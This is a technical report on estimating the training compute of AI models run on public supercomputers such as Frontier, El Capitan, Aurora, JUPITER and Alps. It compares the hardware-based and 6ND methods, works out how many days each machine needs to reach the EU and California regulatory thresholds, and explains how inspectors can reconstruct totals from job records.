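For the trillion-parameter model on Frontier, p was 64 and m was 1,600, so the chips were idle for less than 4% of the time. Idle time rises when data parallelism splits the same batch among more copies of the model, and all of Frontier could hold 150 copies. The largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of for an open language model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 text sequences. Each copy would get only 53 sequences, and the chips would be idle 54% of the time. A bigger batch would reduce the idle time, but very large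 batches can make training fail.

The same formula accounts for much of the difference between the two largest AERIS models. The 80-billion-parameter model used a batch of 260 samples, compared with 1,960 for the 40-billion one, and its chips spent about 32% of the time waiting, compared with 12%. The formula can't explain the low MFU of the smallest model, which had too little computation to keep its chips busy between exchanges of data.

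As machines grow, it gets harder to keep communication between chips from slowing training. Developers try to send data while the chips are still calculating, and this cut AxoNN's time per step by about a fifth on 8,192 dies. But on 32,768 dies, communication took so long that speed per die was little more than half that on 512.

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic, because the software must send each token to the chips that hold its experts. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues found it faster to send every token to every chip in a group than only to the chips that needed it, because the communication software handled the regular pattern better, despite the extra data. With this and other changes, they trained the 220-billion-parameter model 1.5 times as fast. Two groups could therefore train the same model on the same machine and report very different utilisation.

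Failures cost time in a different way. Reflection AI had to restart Beam's pretraining 103 times in three weeks. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Training steps completed since the last saved copy were lost and had to be repeated. Goodput was 73% before the company fixed a series of problems and 92% in the last part of the run. (The cluster also did other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days.)

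Failures need not reduce utilisation this much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that interruptions every three hours reduced the utilisation of Meta's Llama 3 run by only about 1%. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues reserve spare nodes so that the software can replace a broken one and restart automatically. The software also checks for nodes that keep running but produce invalid numbers, which would otherwise corrupt the saved copies.

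### Counting from the model and its data

The second method, 6 × parameters × tokens, does not depend on utilisation, so restarts, slow networks and idle chips do not affect the result. It is often written 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, not chips, and D is the number of tokens. A developer knows both numbers exactly and can calculate the total before training starts.

The formula leaves out attention, but this makes little difference for most models. Erben and colleagues compare it with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, whose training included some texts of 131,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. They advise a more detailed count when training is mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or longer.

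The error can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, where N must include only the active parameters. Counting all 501.3 billion of Beam's parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for its pretraining, 21 times the correct figure. Other designs use the same parameters several times on one input. An image model, for example, may apply one small set of parameters at thousands of positions, so its compute depends on image size as well as parameter count.

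Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula as the main method for regulators. It is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or the amount of data. These are good reasons for a company with secrets to protect, but they are weaker for a public laboratory that publishes its model size and token count, especially on a machine where measured utilisation varies as much as it does on Frontier or Aurora. For an ordinary language model trained there, 6ND should be the main estimate, and the hardware formula should be used to check it.

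### What the two estimates mean near a threshold

Erben and colleagues compare the two methods for 23 models whose developers published enough information for both. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of ±0.68. This agreement is close enough for most purposes, since the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but not for a model near 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30%. If this is 30% of the reported figure, the true total for any report between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be above or below the threshold of 10^25. For example, a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. The allowance doesn't change the legal threshold, so a developer who wants to be safely below it would have to keep the estimate under 7.7 × 10^24.

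Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 can both be within 30% of the truth if the truth lies between them. If they differ by a factor of more than about 1.86, at least one must be outside that margin. The spread that Erben and colleagues report suggests that this happens with some real models, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

Their proposal is to ask developers for both estimates and use the harmonic mean:

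harmonic mean = 2ab / (a + b)

The choice of average can determine whether EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If 6ND gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware formula gives 1.19 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.02 × 10^25, just over it.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate than to the higher one and cannot exceed twice the lower one. This helps when the hardware figure is far too high. Using the assigned share for Beam, for example, would give estimates of 3.3 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^25, and their harmonic mean, 5.9 × 10^24, would still be on the correct side of the threshold. But a developer can also lower the result by understating only one of the estimates, which fits badly with the preference of Erben and colleagues for overcounting when monitoring data is unclear. And if one estimate contains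 an identifiable mistake, correcting the mistake is better than averaging that estimate with a good one.

A cross-check also needs a utilisation figure that wasn't calculated from 6ND. Developers usually calculate MFU from 6ND, and if they then put that MFU into the hardware formula, they get 6ND back, so the agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that either is correct. An independent figure can come from a profiler, which records the operations a chip performs. Singh and colleagues used one in a small experiment, and its count matched their formula.

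Without a profiler, an inspector can still calculate the utilisation that a developer's report implies. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, which would allow a good deal of under-reporting. Measured speeds on the same machine allow a tighter test. Suppose a group used 4,096 Frontier dies for 30 days and reported 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The dies could have performed 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP at peak, so the implied utilisation is 2.5%, whereas AxoNN achieved about 28% on the same number of dies. The group may have spent most of the month on failed runs or on something other than training, but its job records should show which.

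## How long an exascale machine needs to reach 10^25 and 10^26

The hardware formula, solved for time, shows how long a machine needs to reach a threshold:

time = threshold / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

### El Capitan

1. Chips: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* gives 44,544 MI300A chips. Another page from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives 46,080, which is four for each of 11,520 nodes.
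2. Peak: AMD rates each chip at 980.6 teraFLOP/s in dense BF16. With the lower chip count, the machine's peak is 4.37 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
3. Utilisation: at 40%, the useful speed is 1.75 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
4. Time: 10^25 divided by that speed is about 572,000 seconds, or 6.6 days. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long, 66 days.

At 20% utilisation, the times double to 13 and 132 days. Dividing the thresholds by the FP64 rating of 1.809 exaFLOP/s gives 64 and 640 days, five to ten times as long as these estimates.

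Livermore also lists a half-precision (16-bit) peak of 18.2 exaFLOP/s for the whole machine, less than half of what AMD's figure implies. This is almost certainly too low. El Capitan scored 16.7 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP using about 43,800 chips, which would be 96% of Livermore's peak for those chips. Frontier, the most efficient accelerator machine on that test, reaches 77% of its peak. At 40% utilisation, Livermore's figure would raise the time for 10^25 FLOP to 16 days.

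The same score suggests that 40% utilisation is optimistic. To reach it, El Capitan would have to train a model slightly faster than it runs HPL-MxP, a benchmark that operators tune for weeks and that needs less communication than training does.

### Days to each threshold on the five machines

Each cell gives the number of days needed to reach 10^25, followed by the number needed to reach 10^26. These figures assume that one project has the whole machine around the clock, but in practice no project gets it for that long.

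| Machine | FP64 rating | BF16 at 20% | BF16 at 40% | FP8 at 20% | FP8 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 53 / 526 | 53 / 529 | 26 / 264 | no FP8 | no FP8 |
| El Capitan | 64 / 640 | 13 / 132 | 6.6 / 66 | 6.6 / 66 | 3.3 / 33 |
| Frontier | 86 / 855 | 39 / 393 | 20 / 197 | no FP8 | no FP8 |
| Aurora | 114 / 1,144 | 19 / 192 | 9.6 / 96 | no FP8 | no FP8 |
| JUPITER | 116 / 1,157 | 25 / 249 | 12 / 124 | 12 / 124 | 6.2 / 62 |

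The FP64 ratings are measurements. The peaks are vendors' specifications multiplied by chip counts, and the two utilisation figures are assumptions.

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives an FP16 peak of 241.2 teraFLOP/s per chip and 22,680 nodes with two chips each. That makes LineShine's total FP16 peak 10.9 exaFLOP/s, a firmer figure than the earlier estimate from its FP64 speed. The chip's CPU cores contain matrix-multiplying circuits, but its speed still only doubles each time the numbers get half as long, down to 16 bits. It is four times as fast in 8-bit integers as in FP16. That could matter in California, where integer operations count toward the threshold, but developers rarely train in 8-bit integers.

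The table uses Aurora's peak at the base clock, 472 teraFLOP/s per chip. Hatanpää and colleagues give 458 teraFLOP/s, which would increase Aurora's times by 3%. Intel's figure for the maximum clock would reduce them by 44%.

For JUPITER, the table uses dense peaks of 989.4 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,978.9 teraFLOP/s in FP8. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* gives these figures for NVIDIA's H200, which is closely related to JUPITER's chips. Frontier's chips support neither FP8 nor sparsity, according to AMD (2024).

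The FP8 columns are optimistic because they assume the same utilisation as in BF16, which would make training twice as fast. Schultheis and Alistarh found FP8 training only about 50% faster. With that gain, El Capitan's 6.6 days in BF16 would fall to 4.4 days rather than 3.3.

### Days at measured training speeds

Research groups have measured training speeds on large parts of three of the machines. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold if the measured speed continued without interruption.

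| Machine and model | Share of chips used | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Days to 10^25 / 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, satellite images | 90% | 1.54 | 75 / 750 |
| Frontier, language (AxoNN), as published | 43% | 1.381 | 84 / 838 |
| Frontier, language (AxoNN), without recomputation | 43% | about 1.04 | 111 / 1,113 |
| Frontier, weather and climate (ORBIT-2) | 85% | 4.1 | 28 / 282 |
| Aurora, weather (AERIS) | 95% | 10.21 | 11 / 113 |

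*Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 6.3 billion parameters on LineShine to compress satellite images, reaching 15.7% of the BF16 peak of the chips used. Existing AI software is written mainly for GPUs, and on LineShine more of the time goes into scheduling and starting calculations. Memory is also a problem, because each chip has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, and reading it from another chip is ten times slower than reading it locally.

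At that speed, LineShine needs 75 days to reach 10^25, compared with 53 days when calculated from its FP64 rating. So the rating can also overstate a machine's AI training speed. At the speeds in the table, LineShine, which is first on the TOP500, would take nearly seven times as long as Aurora, which is fourth.

On Frontier, AxoNN's published speed is within 2% of the HPL rating, so the rating gives almost the right time to reach 10^25 operations, 86 days instead of 84. The match is a coincidence. The rating leaves out the faster BF16 circuits, but this is offset because AxoNN used less than half the machine and got only 22% of the advertised peak from that part. At AxoNN's speed, 10^26 would take about 2.3 years, or three years if recomputed activations are not counted.

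*ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sustained 4.1 exaFLOP/s on Frontier, three times AxoNN's published speed, on twice as many dies. It trained models with up to 10 billion parameters that add fine detail to coarse weather and climate data. These were much smaller than AxoNN's 320-billion-parameter model, so the dies had less data to exchange. The batches were also far larger, at 671 million tokens compared with AxoNN's 16.8 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. A language model might not train well with batches that large, so 28 days to 10^25 may not be achievable for the kind of model that the thresholds mainly cover.

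Evidence for JUPITER is weaker because it comes from small runs and a different machine. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes training image models of human brain tissue on 64 to 256 of JUPITER's chips. Pretraining took 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP and 315,973 chip-hours in total, which is 83 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 8.4% of the BF16 peak. The whole of JUPITER would need 59 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at that speed per chip. Singh and colleagues' AxoNN runs on Alps, which has the same chip, reached about 17.5% of peak after the correction for recomputation. JUPITER would need 28 days at that rate.

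The 20% and 40% figures for El Capitan come from experience on other machines. Based on the measured results above, 20% is probably the better guess for a large language model, and even that may be too high on a first attempt.

### How much each assumption matters

The next table changes one input at a time in the El Capitan estimate of 6.6 days for 10^25. The same factors apply to 10^26.

| Change | Days to 10^25 | Factor |
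|---|---|---|
| 46,080 chips instead of 44,544 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| 20% utilisation instead of 40% | 13 | 2 |
| 15.7% utilisation, as on LineShine | 17 | 2.5 |
| FP8, with the same utilisation | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| FP8, with a realistic 50% gain | 4.4 | 0.67 |
| Sparse BF16 peak, by mistake | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Livermore's half-precision peak | 16 | 2.4 |
| Allowance of 50% for failures and bugs | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| FP64 rating instead of peak × utilisation | 64 | 9.7 |

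The allowance for failures comes from *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark assumes H100s training in FP8 at 40% utilisation and gets 3.47 million chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP, then multiplies the cost by 1.5 because real runs go wrong. JUPITER's 23,536 chips would take 6.1 days to supply 3.47 million chip-hours, in line with the table of five machines, and about nine days with the allowance.

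Differences in reported chip counts hardly affect the estimated time. Dongarra lists 9,408 nodes for Frontier and *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) lists 9,856, a difference of 5%. The serious errors come from misjudging utilisation or using the wrong peak performance figure.

Errors in the same direction multiply. Someone who takes El Capitan's sparse FP8 peak from the AMD datasheet and assumes 40% utilisation would conclude that the machine reaches 10^25 in 1.7 days. With the dense BF16 peak from the same datasheet, 20% utilisation and Clark's allowance, the answer is 20 days, twelve times as long.

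Errors can also cancel. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues lists ORBIT-2 at about 16% utilisation on 65,536 GPUs, which seems to assume that each GPU has the peak of a whole MI250X, 383 teraFLOP/s. But Frontier has only about 38,000 of these chips, so the 65,536 must be dies, each with half that peak, and the true utilisation is about 33%. Multiplying 16% by 65,536 and by 383 teraFLOP/s still gives the correct speed, because the utilisation is half its true value and the peak is double. But applying 16% to Frontier's actual peak of 14.7 exaFLOP/s gives 48 days to reach 10^25, instead of the 24 days that 33% gives.

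Lower utilisation also offsets part of the gain from a faster number format. FP8 doubles the BF16 peak but does not speed up the rest of the machine, so utilisation usually falls. For example, a run that reaches 40% of the BF16 peak and becomes 50% faster in FP8 uses only 30% of the FP8 peak. Treating format and utilisation as independent and taking the best case for both is therefore wrong.

The tenfold difference between the thresholds usually affects the estimated time more than the choice of inputs does. Unless several assumptions are badly wrong, El Capitan needs days or weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and months to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

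### Newer machines built for AI

National laboratories are now buying machines mainly for AI, and the headline speeds of these machines are even less useful than El Capitan's. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy, NVIDIA and Oracle announced Solstice, with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000, both for Argonne. The announcement gave a combined speed of 2,200 exaFLOP/s. At that speed, the pair would reach 10^26 FLOP in under 13 hours.

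That speed is 20 petaFLOP/s per chip, which matches NVIDIA's sparse FP4 rating. In dense BF16, a Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.25 petaFLOP/s, so the combined peak is about 248 exaFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the pair would need 11.7 days to reach 10^26, more than twenty times as long as it would take at the headline speed.

Japan's planned FugakuNEXT needs a similar correction. Its target of 600 exaFLOP/s is for sparse FP8, which corresponds to about 150 in dense BF16.

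| Machine | Status | BF16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Days to 10^25, at 20% / 40% | Days to 10^26, at 20% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice (US) | announced | 225 | 2.6 / 1.3 | 26 / 13 |
| FugakuNEXT (Japan) | planned for about 2030 | 150 | 3.9 / 1.9 | 39 / 19 |
| Equinox (US) | announced | 22.5 | 26 / 13 | 257 / 129 |
| CNIS (China) | running | 21 (FP16) | 27 / 14 | 273 / 137 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | running | 10.3 | 56 / 28 | 562 / 281 |
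| Lux (US) | running | 10.2 | 57 / 28 | 570 / 285 |
| Hangang (South Korea) | running | about 8 | 72 / 36 | 722 / 361 |

Equinox was due in the first half of 2026. If it matched the HPL speed per chip of SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses B200 chips of the same Blackwell generation, the complete machine would score about 330 petaFLOP/s and rank 13th on the November 2026 list. The list has no new machine at that speed. Equinox may be running even so, since its operators may not have entered it, or it may use the B300 chip, which has almost no FP64 capability.

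Lux made the TOP500 list. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, describes it as the first of two machines that AMD is developing under a $1 billion deal with the Department of Energy. The second is Discovery, which Oak Ridge expects to receive in 2028.

The highest new entry was Hangang, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), it has the same GH200 chips as JUPITER and a rating of 342.6 petaFLOP/s. The BF16 estimate is based on about 8,100 chips, the number that rating implies at JUPITER's HPL speed per chip.

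CNIS, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, is not in the TOP500's top ten, although its hardware would probably put it there. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, which gives an FP64 peak of about 1.5 exaFLOP/s. CNIS's 16-bit peak is nearly twice LineShine's, so it may well be better for training AI.

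Several other machines lack the published detail needed for such an estimate. IT Brief UK lists Discovery, Mission and Vision among recent contracts won by the manufacturer HPE, the last two for Los Alamos. Doudna, which Dell is building for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was due in late 2026. The 2025 announcements of these four machines gave no chip counts. Doudna's gave a target of more than ten times the "scientific output" of its predecessor, which doesn't convert into FLOP/s. The French machine Alice Recoque is meant to exceed 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL, but an HPL target isn't enough to work out a BF16 peak.

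### Comparison with frontier training runs

AI companies usually spend two to four months on the main training run of a frontier model. Longer runs are unattractive because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. The table shows how many operations each machine would perform in 90 days at 20% to 40% of its BF16 peak. It also shows how long each would take to reach 10^27 operations, roughly the training compute that EconoTimes attributes to the leading models.

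| Machine | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^25 | 7 to 14 years |
| Frontier | 2.3 to 4.6 × 10^25 | 5 to 11 years |
| JUPITER | 3.6 to 7.2 × 10^25 | 3.4 to 6.8 years |
| Aurora | 4.7 to 9.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 to 5.3 years |
| El Capitan | 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.8 to 3.6 years |
| Solstice (announced) | 3.5 to 7.0 × 10^26 | 4 to 8 months |

All five exascale machines could pass the EU's threshold in a run of normal length, even LineShine at its measured speed. Frontier would need almost the full four months at AxoNN's corrected speed.

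At up to 40% utilisation in BF16, only El Capitan and Aurora could reach 10^26 within four months. El Capitan would need at least 22% utilisation and Aurora at least 32%. If FP8 made training 50% faster, El Capitan would need 88 days even if its BF16 utilisation were only 20%, and JUPITER would need 83 days if its BF16 utilisation were 40%.

None of the five exascale machines could train a model of 10^27 FLOP in a reasonable time. The 10^27 figure comes from a news report on a political dispute, so it is only a rough guide, though plausible given the hardware companies own. Reaching 10^27 in 100 days at 40% utilisation takes about 290,000 H100s running in BF16. 翁 cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's installed AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, so such a run would need about 2% of them. The five machines together are equivalent to about 124,000 H100s in BF16,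 less than 1% of the total.

A training run can also last as long as a frontier run but use far less compute. The French language model Lucie 7B trained for about three months on part of the Jean Zay supercomputer, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Training its 7 billion parameters on about 2.3 trillion tokens took roughly 10^23 FLOP, which El Capitan could perform in about an hour and a half at 40% utilisation.

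## What training runs on public supercomputers have used

Language models trained on public supercomputers have used far less compute than the machines could supply. Of the models compared below, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 used the most, at about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little over three-quarters of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and El Capitan could perform that many operations in about five days at 40% utilisation. One reason is that research groups share these machines and compete for time on them.

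### How research groups get computing time

The US Department of Energy distributes most of the time on Frontier and Aurora through two yearly competitions. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) awards up to 60% of the total. ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge) awards about another fifth, for work closer to the department's own priorities, and the laboratories allocate the rest. An INCITE award on Frontier has typically been around 500,000 to 1 million node-hours a year.

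In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and host countries jointly fund machines such as JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. EuroHPC holds calls for projects of different sizes, with Extreme Scale Access for the largest. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes language models trained entirely on synthetic text, credits an award from this call on MareNostrum 5 and separate allocations from GENCI, the French national computing agency. EuroHPC has also held a competition for AI companies, the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, which divided 8 million chip-hours among four winners. The average share, two million chip-hours, would come to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP on A100 chips at 35% utilisation.

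The Apertus project, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), had more than that. It trains on CSCS's machine, Alps. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports that the second generation of models received 9 million chip-hours. At the BF16 peak of Alps' GH200 chips, that is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, so the project could have reached 10^25 by using the whole award to train one model at 31% utilisation. Instead, it trained two models and also needed time for experiments and evaluation.

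Frontier's standard queue limits even the largest jobs to 12 hours, so even a group with a large award can't start a run and leave it going for a month. A 12-hour job using every node would perform about 2.2 × 10^23 operations at 35% utilisation. That exceeds the lower EU figure of 10^23, but reaching 10^25 would take 46 such jobs.

A long training run is therefore a chain of jobs, each starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training state) left by the previous job. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains how this worked for the first Apertus models. The scheduler warned each job shortly before its time ran out, so that it could save a final checkpoint and stop cleanly. Another setting let only one job in the chain run at a time. The jobs also saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps,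 or roughly every 24 minutes on 4,096 chips.

Other users' needs can interrupt a run too. While Xu and colleagues were training Apertus 1.5, another project needed all of Alps for about two weeks, so they had to train at night and on weekends. Their own reservation grew over time from about 150 nodes to 600, still less than a quarter of the machine's 2,688 GH200 nodes.

### Converting node-hours into operations

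Each Frontier node has four MI250X chips, and Yin, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*, give a peak of 383 teraFLOP/s per chip. A node-hour at peak speed is therefore

4 × 3.83 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3,600 s ≈ 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP

At 35% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.2 million node-hours, or 23 days on all 9,408 nodes. That utilisation is optimistic for a large model, because Yin and colleagues reached about 40% at best with models of around a billion parameters. At the 17% estimated earlier for AxoNN's largest test, the same total would take 10.7 million node-hours.

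Node-hours on different machines are not interchangeable, because the nodes have different chips. The table assumes 35% utilisation in BF16 throughout.

| Machine | Chips per node | Peak FLOP per node-hour | Node-hours to 10^25 | Days on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4 MI250X | 5.5 × 10^18 | 5.2 million | 23 |
| Aurora | 6 Max 1550 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 2.8 million | 11 |
| El Capitan | 4 MI300A | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.0 million | 7.6 |
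| JUPITER | 4 GH200 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.0 million | 14 |
| Alps | 4 GH200 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.0 million | 31 |

An award of 1 million node-hours on Frontier yields about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25. To reach the threshold in one year, a group would need at least five times a typical award, or about 6% of Frontier's 82 million annual node-hours.

A training run on Frontier could not reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations through the normal allocation procedure. It would take 52 million node-hours, and INCITE can allocate at most about 49 million on Frontier each year across all projects. The limit comes from allocation policy rather than hardware, since Frontier could do the work in about 230 days.

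### Finished models and their totals

The table of finished models below uses the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens, except for the Apertus models. The parameter and token counts come from the developers' own publications:

- *ALIA 40b instruct 2606*, the model card of a Spanish public model;
- *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), on a model for all 24 official EU languages;
- Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, on two Japanese models;
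- Vooturi and colleagues, on the Mula models trained on Aurora;
- Yin and colleagues, on MatGPT, a model for materials science trained on Frontier.

For the first Apertus model with 70 billion parameters, *Apertus* (2025) gives a total of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Machine and scale | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps, as Apertus 1.0, then 2,048 chips | 70 billion | 17.2 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% |
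| Apertus 1.0 70B | Alps, up to 4,096 chips | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| ALIA-40B | MareNostrum 5, over eight months | 40 billion | 9.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Alps, as Apertus 1.0, then 1,024 chips | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.7 × 10^23 | 10% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | ABCI | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6% |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5% |
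| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | ABCI | 3.8 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay, 574,564 chip-hours | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1 × 10^23 | 1% |
| Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora, 1,536 chips | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| MatGPT 6.7B | Frontier | 6.7 billion | 15 billion | 6 × 10^20 | 0.006% |

None of these models has reached 10^25. Larger runs may exist that nobody has published, especially in China or on classified machines.

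The figure for Apertus 1.0 70B is close to the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the simple formula gives. The formula leaves out attention, which probably accounts for most of the 7% difference.

Apertus 1.5 continues the training of Apertus 1.0, so its total training compute includes the earlier run. Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, then on 0.22 trillion tokens in increasingly long sequences. For each phase, they report the tokens processed and operations performed per chip per second. Dividing operations by tokens gives about 4.6 × 10^11 operations per token in the main stages and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last phase, which used sequences of 262,144 tokens. At that length, attention accounts for about two-thirds of the operations. The additional training comes to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP across all phases.

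Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to the total, but they are unlikely to have taken the model past the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. They would have had to use nearly twice as many operations as the additional pretraining, and the fine-tuning set has only 3.7 million samples. Training the same model on another 4.7 trillion tokens would take it past the threshold. A public model could therefore cross the threshold in stages, even if no single run came close.

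A longer training run doesn't necessarily use more compute. *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes the training of ALIA-40B. The model's first 6.9 trillion tokens took more than eight months and about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Apertus 1.0 70B took four times as many operations in about three months.

As with Beam, the total number of parameters can be a poor guide to training compute. LLM-jp-4's larger model has 32 billion parameters, but only 3.8 billion are active per token, so training it took less than half as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter model.

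The models from the two American exascale machines are the smallest in the table. Vooturi and colleagues trained Mula-7B-A1B on 2.4% of Aurora's chips. At the speed of the AERIS weather model, all of Aurora could have done the same number of operations in 51 minutes. They stopped training their 220-billion-parameter model after 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that training worked at that size. That run used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Training on the full 4 trillion tokens would have used only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

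### Rebuilding a total from a centre's records

A public computing centre usually records which project used which nodes and when, because it charges projects for their time. The scheduler's log gives each job's account, number of nodes, start and end times, and exit status. The centre also keeps a running total of each project's node-hours, and sensors record power, temperature and network traffic.

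These records supply the number of chips and the duration for the hardware formula, but not the speed at which the chips worked.

*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an Italian language model, fills this gap with measured speeds. The developers multiplied the average speed in each training phase by its chip-hours and added up the results. Pretraining took about 235,000 A100 chip-hours at an average utilisation of 21%, or 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the total for all phases was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Utilisation reached 31% in the fastest parts of the run, and using that figure for all of pretraining would have made the estimate almost 50% too high.

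Apertus 1.5 allows a stricter test because Xu and colleagues publish the job records as well as the speeds. The 70-billion-parameter model's pretraining ran in 130 segments, which occupied 2,048 chips for a total of 867 hours. Multiplying each phase's duration by its steady speed gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while calculating from the tokens gives 1.1 × 10^24. The first figure is higher because it includes time lost to job start-up, checkpoints and stalls before failures, a loss of goodput like Beam's.

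Whether the estimate for Apertus 1.0 falls above or below the EU threshold depends on which record is used. *Apertus* reports about 6 million chip-hours of training, which it describes as an underestimate. It also reports about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Coles and colleagues measured 723 tokens per second per chip at the largest scale, equivalent to about 33% utilisation. At that speed, 6 million chip-hours yield 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the published total, while 8.8 million yield 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The second estimate must be too high, because it implies that the model trained on 23 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, but an inspector with only the job records and the best measured speed wouldn't know this.

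The error can be much larger. Lucie 7B used 574,564 H100-hours, which *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* puts at roughly 5% of the yearly capacity of Jean Zay's H100 partition. Running at peak speed for those hours, the GPUs would perform 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times the roughly 10^23 that the model needed. Either the training was very slow or the hours include other work. An inspector who assumed 35% utilisation would estimate about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is seven times too high.

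### Where the records fall short

Restarts complicate the count even when the log is complete. When Apertus 1.0 was training on 4,096 chips, a crash just before a checkpoint could waste up to 1.9 × 10^21 operations. A total based on job records includes those operations, although they contributed nothing to the finished model.

A project's account also covers much more than pretraining. The logged pretraining of both Apertus 1.5 models took about 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours, and the rest went to post-training, evaluation, experiments and other work. If an inspector attributed all 9 million to the larger model at 25% utilisation, the estimate for the new training alone would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times too high.

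Other projects have the same mixture on a smaller scale. *Samples, Sources, Space* reports the accelerator-hours used by the brain-imaging project on JUPITER. Of these, 9% went on testing what the models had learned, and the published hours leave out earlier training attempts that the researchers later replaced. Liu and colleagues ran a neural network on 128 H200 chips for a day and a half to rate 24.5 billion web documents for educational value. This would look like an AI job in a scheduler log, but it did not train LLM-jp-4. Job names, scripts and saved checkpoints can help sort such jobs if the project kept them and labelled them honestly.

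The problem of programs sharing a chip, which Erben and colleagues raise, matters less on the largest machines because they normally give each job whole nodes. But a node's role may change. CSCS divides Alps into platforms for simulation, weather forecasting and machine learning, and moves nodes between them by changing their labels. Coles and colleagues say this helped to speed up the Apertus training when deadlines approached. An inspector would therefore need a dated list of the nodes in each platform.

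### What an inspector should ask for

Erben and colleagues want developers to keep utilisation logs for the whole of training, but advise regulators not to demand them for every chip. With 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and per-chip logs would be unwieldy. They suggest that regulators instead accept the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time.

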